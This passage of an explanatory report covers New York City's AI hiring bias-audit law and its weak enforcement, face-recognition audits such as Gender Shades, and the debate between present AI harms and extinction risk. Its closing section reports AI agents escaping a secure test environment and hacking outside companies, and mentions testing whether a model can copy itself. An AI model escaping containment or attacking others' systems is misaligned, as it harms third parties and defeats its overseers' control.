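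Gender Shades made the same point about faces, but the city's rule only resembles the study. The rule takes its sex and race categories from a federal workforce reporting form and cites neither the study nor the Algorithmic Justice League.

The audit's calculations can also miss disparities. An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. When a tool gives scores instead of pass-or-fail decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, this comparison could miss a serious imbalance among the people interviewed.

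Auditors can also pool data from several employers, even ones hiring for quite different jobs. A tool that favours one group for warehouse work and another for office work might then look balanced overall. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

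### Who complied, and who checked

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell students look for employers' bias audits and notices to candidates a few months after enforcement began. The students searched employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

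The missing audits could mean that many employers broke the law or that they use no covered software, and nobody outside the companies can tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers can use identical software, and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it did not.

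The published audits had suspiciously good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. In a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

An employer with a bad ratio may well be better off breaking the audit law than publishing evidence that could be used against it in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation lasting a whole year, and a lawsuit can cost far more. The employers in the sample recruit Cornell graduates, so compliance might differ in retail or warehouse jobs. By November 2024, only 116 audits were known to be public.

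The New York State Comptroller then reviewed the city department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

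The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 came from lists of companies with public audits. The reviews therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply, not the much larger number that had posted no audit.

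The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to research why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. Those two recommendations seem to have mattered most, because a job applicant usually can't know that unaudited software rejected them. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it had that power and rarely used it.

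WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns clients to expect the department to have more money and staff and to enforce the law more aggressively under Sam Levine, a former Federal Trade Commission official. The warning applies to all of the department's work, which covers far more than hiring software.

### What the League wanted from audit laws

In June 2022, three months before the city proposed its first draft of the rule, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?* They had catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They made six recommendations to policymakers:

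1. Require independent audits against clearly defined standards.
2. Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
3. Make the main findings public so that others can review them.
4. Take real-world harm into account, including through a standard way to report incidents.
5. Involve the people most likely to be harmed.
6. Evaluate the auditors, and perhaps accredit them.

At least as written, New York's law does reasonably well on notice and publication. It requires independent auditors, but the only standard is a set of ratios with no threshold. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, and nobody has to consult applicants. People can report harm through the helpline.

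Accrediting auditors might not help much by itself. The worst failures in New York came when employers decided whether they needed an audit and whether to publish it, and a better-qualified auditor has no say in either decision. A public register of every hiring tool in use, with a reason for each claimed exemption, would address those failures more directly.

### Europe, Colorado and Washington

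None of the three other regimes most often compared with New York's had a bias-audit requirement for hiring software in force in December 2026.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes furthest. It treats hiring software and many uses of face recognition as high-risk, and developers of such systems will have to examine their data for bias and report accuracy. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but European negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027. Some bans have applied since February 2025, including one on indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases.

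The European Commission's 2020 *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which set out the plans for the EU's AI Act, cites Buolamwini and Gebru's Gender Shades in a footnote on biased face analysis. The Act itself warns that inaccurate biometric identification can lead to discrimination, but it doesn't cite the paper.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and to carry out impact assessments. The legislature delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that covers notice, explanations and human review and is due to take effect in January 2027. The 2024 law's focus on unequal outcomes resembles the League's, but its text mentions neither the League nor Gender Shades.

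Federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that are neutral on their face but hit one group harder. An order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. The April order weakens New York's law without changing its text. Impact ratios measure disparate impact, and one reason employers had to worry about publishing a low ratio was that federal investigators might see it. Employers can still face private lawsuits and claims under the city's own human rights law.

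### Audits that improve surveillance

Someone who thinks the police should not have face recognition at all has good reason to be uneasy about Gender Shades. The companies it audited responded by making their software work better on dark faces, which also makes it more useful for watching dark-skinned people.

Repairing these systems also requires data from people. After the audit, IBM assembled Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million Flickr photographs, to help researchers make face analysis fairer. The photographers had released their work under Creative Commons licences, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to take part in face recognition research. Raji and colleagues also describe a start-up that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect images of millions of citizens' faces without asking them.

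They found a smaller version of the problem in their own benchmark. The celebrity photo collection they used contained few Black people, so they had to include a larger share of the photos of Black celebrities to balance the groups. A picture of a Black celebrity was twice as likely to be included as a picture of a white one. Correcting a dataset this way therefore exposes the people it underrepresented to a greater loss of privacy.

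Buolamwini's reply is that accurate systems can be abused too, which concedes much of the objection. *Saving Face*, which she co-wrote, argues that a bad audit result is a reason to halt a system, but a good one is never enough to justify using it. This position is coherent and explains why she could publish error rates while campaigning for a moratorium. But auditors don't control how their results are used. A company can fix the failures they found and advertise the improvement to police, and auditors who hold this position can only object. The events of 2020 count somewhat in the auditors' favour, since the best-known companies did pull back from the police market after their software had improved.

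The US Transportation Security Administration photographs travellers at many checkpoints and uses software to compare each face with the picture on the traveller's identity document. Travellers may refuse and have an officer check the document instead. Through its Freedom Flyers campaign, the Algorithmic Justice League has encouraged people to refuse and has collected their accounts of what happened at the checkpoint.

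Many travellers who filled in a campaign group's form reported that nobody had told them they could refuse a face scan. They aren't a random sample of passengers, so their reports can't show how common this is. But a lower error rate would not solve the problem they describe, because travellers can't use a right to refuse that they don't know about.

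## Unmasking AI and the dispute over which AI risks come first, 2022 to 2026

In her 2022 doctoral thesis, Buolamwini argued that algorithmic audits rely on "decontextualized metrics", leave out the harm to people and don't necessarily prompt anyone to fix the problem. A table of error rates can't convey what it is like to be misclassified as a man by a machine, or to learn after an airport face scan that you could have refused it. She proposed a companion method, the evocative audit, which shows how a system's failures affect particular people.

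Her example is "AI, Ain't I a Woman?", a spoken poem released as a video in 2018. The title comes from a speech attributed to the abolitionist Sojourner Truth. The video shows photographs of famous Black women, including Oprah Winfrey, Michelle Obama and Serena Williams, next to the wrong labels that commercial software gave them. Buolamwini calls this kind of display a counter-demo because it lets an audience watch a product fail, whereas a company's demo shows it working. She did the same with the white mask in her TED talk.

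Famous women were a shrewd choice for the poem because viewers already know the correct label. But the poem can't show how often the software fails. A patient person could probably find famous white men whom the same software mislabels, and a benchmark is needed to show that this happens less often. In her thesis, Buolamwini pairs the poem with Gender Shades and reports that the two have reached more than a million people. The poem's method also works better for failures that viewers can easily recognize. They can see at a glance that a label on Oprah Winfrey's face is wrong, but a rejected loan application looks much the same whether or not the software was fair.

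### The book and the excoded

Random House published Buolamwini's *Unmasking AI* on 31 October 2023. IEEE Spectrum (2024), an engineering association's magazine, summarised it as a reminder that default settings aren't neutral, that convenient datasets can carry legal and ethical problems, and that benchmarks may measure the wrong things. Buolamwini also argues that even after organisations have adopted a tool, "the choice to stop is a viable and necessary option". When the magazine asked about this, she cited Facebook, which deleted a billion faceprints around the time of a $650 million settlement over its use of face data.

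She also told the magazine that the companies she audited repeatedly lacked "internal awareness" of their systems' limitations. This testimony is useful because Gender Shades could not show who knew about the defects, and it suggests neglect more than concealment. Her commercial argument is less convincing. She tells engineers that a product that works badly for women or people of colour puts its maker at a disadvantage, but three companies were selling such products in 2017, which suggests that customers did not reliably punish them.

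In a sympathetic interview, *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, Syed (2023) shared Buolamwini's optimism that people can demand a better path. They also discussed the book's main addition to her vocabulary, "the excoded", which refers to people whom AI systems harm or put at risk, whereas the coded gaze concerns the people who shape those systems. A hospital can excode a patient by using an algorithm that rules out an organ transplant, and a landlord can excode a tenant through screening software. Buolamwini says no one is immune, though people who are already marginalised face more risk.

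The word usefully connects cases from separate fields, such as medicine, lending and housing, but it is also very broad. There are fewer donor organs than patients, so any way of allocating them leaves somebody out, with or without software. To establish that an algorithm wronged a patient, someone has to show that a fairer method would have decided differently.

### Her case on existential risk

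On 30 October 2023, MIT Technology Review published *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from *Unmasking AI*. In it, Buolamwini challenged the argument that AI might wipe out humanity, a danger often called existential risk, or "x-risk". In May that year, more than 100 AI professors and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

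Buolamwini begins her argument with harms that don't require superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Police software can already pick out the wrong suspect, and a self-driving car that tracks pedestrians badly can already kill one. She concludes that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real".

This conclusion doesn't follow. A harm that is already happening deserves serious attention, but danger also depends on how bad a possible harm would be and how likely it is. Governments prepare for pandemics that haven't started. Buolamwini includes people who are only at risk of harm in her definition of the excoded, so she doesn't limit her own concern to harms that have already happened. Sentience is also irrelevant, because most safety researchers worry about what a system can do and what goals it pursues.

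She then argues that putting hypothetical harms first diverts money and lawmakers' attention from existing ones. Researchers have tested part of this claim.

Buolamwini then argues that if companies really fear their tools could end humanity, they could show it by not releasing them. This is a fair test of their sincerity. A laboratory can reply that a less careful rival would release something similar, but then it should be lobbying for a law that binds both.

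Finally, she objects to treating physical violence as the worst kind of harm. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung used the term "structural violence" for the harm institutions do by keeping people from meeting basic needs. When AI helps deny people health care, housing or work, Buolamwini writes, it "can kill us slowly". She gives no estimate of how many people die this way, and one would be hard to produce because hospitals and landlords were turning people away long before they used software.

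Buolamwini puts existing harms first, but she partly agrees with the other side. She opposes AI in weapons because it can be lethal, supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and says she is "not opposed to preventing the creation of fatal AI systems". She rejects the further prediction that sentient systems will destroy everyone.

When IEEE Spectrum asked Buolamwini about superintelligence in January 2024, she replied that the x-risk she worries about is "the x-risk of being excoded". Her answer makes her priorities clear, but it changes the meaning of "x-risk" and doesn't indicate how likely she thinks extinction is. She has continued to discuss airport face scans, including in an interview with Millman on the podcast *Design Matters*. PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters* (2026) posted an interview with her in July, which may be a repeat.

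### Aligned with whose values?

Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. In *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023), a podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology, Buolamwini challenged the assumptions of technology leaders who promote alignment. Her challenge follows directly from the idea of the coded gaze. If a system already carries the priorities of the people who shape it, aligning it more closely with those people could make things worse for everyone else, so someone has to ask whose values it should follow.

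How strong this argument is depends on the kind of failure. One American health system wanted to give extra care to the patients who needed it most, but its software used past spending to estimate need. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so the software discriminated against them. It failed to do what its owners wanted, and better alignment would have helped. But if a government wants to track protesters by their faces and the software does this perfectly, the system is aligned with its owner and the protesters are worse off. Technical work on alignment offers them little unless it comes with some say over who sets the goals.

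### Why safety researchers want both

The health system example comes from *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), a TIME essay by two researchers who had helped to organise the extinction statement. They argue that present harms and extinction risk share causes: nobody knows how to build AI that reliably behaves as intended, competition rewards companies for releasing it before they have checked it properly, and accountability is weak. The Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty.

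Brauner and Chan propose four remedies:

1. Give the public more control over computing power and data.
2. Have independent auditors examine AI laboratories.
3. Require human oversight of critical decisions, and avoid uses such as lethal autonomous weapons.
4. Spend less on making AI smarter and more on safety, transparency and social effects.

Buolamwini already supports much of this. In proposing the second remedy, the authors cite the discovery of bias in face recognition as evidence that audits work. They concede, though, that work on the two problems sometimes differs. When it does, the two compete for resources. An auditor who spends a month testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer can't spend that month on tenant-screening software. More money would ease the conflict, but someone would still have to divide it between the two.

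*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. The essay responds to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that monitors automated decisions, says that it takes long-term risks seriously but that superintelligence gets outsized attention.

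Safety researchers also argue for starting early. Brauner and Chan point out that even 20 years is a short time in which to build international rules, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, expected AI to surpass human abilities within five to 20 years. In The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers to mad scientists who say they are breeding brilliant razor crabs to run factories and weapons. He says you might laugh at them, but you should start to worry once they show some progress.

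The history of Gender Shades helps explain the urgency. The companies improved their software after outsiders caught it failing. That sequence depends on people surviving the first failure and being able to fix its cause, so it would be no use against a failure that killed everyone. This doesn't make such a failure likely, but if the chance is more than tiny, waiting for proof is a poor policy.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

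In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk make the public less concerned about the harms AI already causes. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

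In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

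The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points in the first study. A similar rise in the third study was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. Whatever they read, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

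One contrary result came from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). In the third study the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. That study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely among its participants. The difference might come from the British half of the second study or from its format, in which each person rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

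The experiments give good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but the evidence can't support a conclusion that broad. Five headlines are few compared with years of news coverage. A person can also rate two problems as highly important without choosing between them, while a research funder or a legislature has to divide a limited budget or limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating chatbots as people, makes the same distinction between individual opinion and institutions.

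Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, safety campaigners who want public support have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

### Lawmakers' attention

Evidence about institutions is thinner. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that former AI insiders warned New York's City Council on 5 October 2026 that humanity could lose control of AI, while four large developers couldn't say how big the risk was. The city barely enforces its bias-audit law, but that enforcement had already failed by 2025 for more mundane reasons. The timing therefore doesn't fit the shift in attention that Buolamwini predicted, although the pattern resembles it.

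Talk of extinction did not push every present harm off the agenda that autumn either. Mollenkamp and Amistoso (2026), in *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day*, reported that data centres and their environmental impact were becoming a pivotal issue in the US midterm elections, and that about 53% of Americans in one poll were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Data centres may be a special case, though, because they can raise electricity bills for a whole state, which gives politicians a stronger reason to act than a biased hiring tool whose victims don't know about it.

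### "Hypothetical" after the events of 2026

Buolamwini called superintelligent agents hypothetical in 2023. Millar (2026) reports in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that AI agents had broken out of a secure test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed further breaches in September, and two days later Google said that its Gemini models had hacked three companies. Millar also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress on capabilities, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call.

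AI agents have now escaped their makers' control and attacked outsiders, which is an early step in many of the scenarios safety researchers describe. These events don't show that AI will kill everyone, so Buolamwini could fairly say that extinction remains hypothetical. But she argued that existing harms matter more because they are real, and that argument now applies to some of the harms she contrasted with them. People hurt by such an attack would also count as excoded under her definition.

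Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author on Gender Shades, draws a different lesson. Gebru now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute and won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026. In a Democracy Now! interview on 1 October 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, she said that technology leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

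The timing helped her case, because two days earlier President Trump and leading AI executives had signed a set of safety standards at the White House. Goodman (2026) notes in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that the standards were voluntary. Buolamwini had given a similar warning in a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, reposted by AIPressRoom, saying there was a real risk of letting technology companies write their own rules.

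Gebru's account of motives is harder to test. In a November podcast, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she linked the apocalyptic talk to defence contracts and to the planned stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, then said the companies were also using it as an excuse not to list. Both could be true at different times, but because her explanation fits either decision, it gets little support from whichever one the companies make. It also doesn't cover everyone who is worried. Brauner and Chan say that most signatories of the 2023 statement were academics outside industry, and it isn't clear how a researcher who resigns from Anthropic over safety would be helping the company sell shares.

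Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), who regard capture by large AI companies as an emergency, studied how it works. The three justifications they found most often were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires light regulation. Fear of extinction was not among them. This suggests that the companies don't need to invoke extinction to pursue capture, though a less common argument can still sway an important official.

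A danger can be real even if a company exploits it. In a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quotes, a critic of doom talk compares reports of models "going rogue" to a bridge collapse, after which people ask who built the bridge so badly, not why it decided to fall. Buolamwini would presumably ask the same about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since someone at OpenAI designed the test environment and someone decided it was secure enough. But builders also need permits before they put up a bridge, because an inspection after a collapse comes too late for the people who were on it. Safety researchers want something similar for the most powerful AI systems.
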